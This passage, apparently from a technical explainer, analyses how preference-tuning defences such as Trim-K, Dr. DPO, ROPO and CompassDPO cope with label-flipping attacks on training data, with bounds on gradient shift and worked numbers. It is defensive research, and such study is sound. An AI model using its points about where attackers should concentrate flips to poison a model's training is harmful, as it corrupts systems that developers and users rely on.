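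Trim-K takes an upper limit of $K$ flips among $N$ pairs and removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores before training. If $\delta$ is the highest remaining score, any flips left in the data can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. A softer version keeps the $K$ pairs but gives them less weight.

Trimming also removes correct pairs, which shifts the gradient even without an attack. If $S$ is the sum of the $K$ highest scores, Yang and colleagues' formula for the total shift is

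$$\frac{S + K\delta}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Without any defence, the attacker could shift the average gradient by at most $S/N$, which is always smaller than the bound guaranteed after trimming. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs have a score of 0.2 and the rest have 0.05. An attacker who flips 500 pairs could shift the average gradient by up to 0.010 with no defence, while the guaranteed bound after trimming is 0.015.

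That guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible effect of removing correct pairs. If the removed pairs had the same average gradient as the rest, the total shift would be at most 0.0026, and trimming would help a lot. Developers can't directly check whether the average gradients match without clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't show which defence works best, and report that trimming helps most when the attacker concentrates on high-scoring pairs.

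### When rare but correct preferences lose weight

A correct label that goes against the general pattern can look exactly like a reversed one. Suppose detailed answers are better in 95% of a dataset's pairs, but the other 5% involve questions that need a plain yes or no. A model that has learned to favour detail will at first rank that 5% wrongly, with strongly negative margins.

DPO gives these pairs a large weight, which helps the model learn the exception, while Dr. DPO gives them a small one. If the average of $\sigma(u)$ across the dataset is 0.95, Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ makes the gradient from a pair at a margin of −4 about 50 times smaller than under DPO, and with $\beta' = 0.5$ nearly 3,000 times smaller. As the model becomes more confident in the general pattern, the exception loses more weight, so the early mistake can become permanent.

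The risk is greatest when the exception is rare, when the model is slow to learn how it differs from the other pairs, and when $\beta'$ is small. A large model might learn early to distinguish yes-or-no questions from other questions, and learn the right preference for them before their weight falls. The same pairs can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one (section six), so a setting that is safe for one model may discard useful data for another.

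The other methods treat the exception differently. ROPO's DPO term still gives it some weight, but the filter may drop the pair, and the replacement teaches the model only that an original response is better than a new one. CompassDPO can swap the label and train the model in the wrong direction, although the budget limits how often this happens. Trim-K doesn't use the model's ranking. It removes pairs whose responses are very different, and these pairs may be the clearest comparisons in the dataset. KLDPO would give extra weight to the exception and to any pairs with reversed labels.

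A consistent error creates the opposite problem. In section five's example of fluent falsehoods, 80% of the labels on certain pairs are wrong. Once the model has learned to agree with the wrong labels, Dr. DPO reduces the weight of the 20% that are right. DPO stops at a margin of −1.39, but Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ keeps increasing the model's confidence in the falsehood.

Developers can test whether a method discards rare preferences by adding a small set of rare but verified preference pairs to the training data, along with a small set of ordinary pairs whose labels have been deliberately reversed. If both sets end up with similar weights, the method doesn't separate rare preferences from errors, and reducing the weight of suspect pairs more strongly will remove correct preferences along with the errors.
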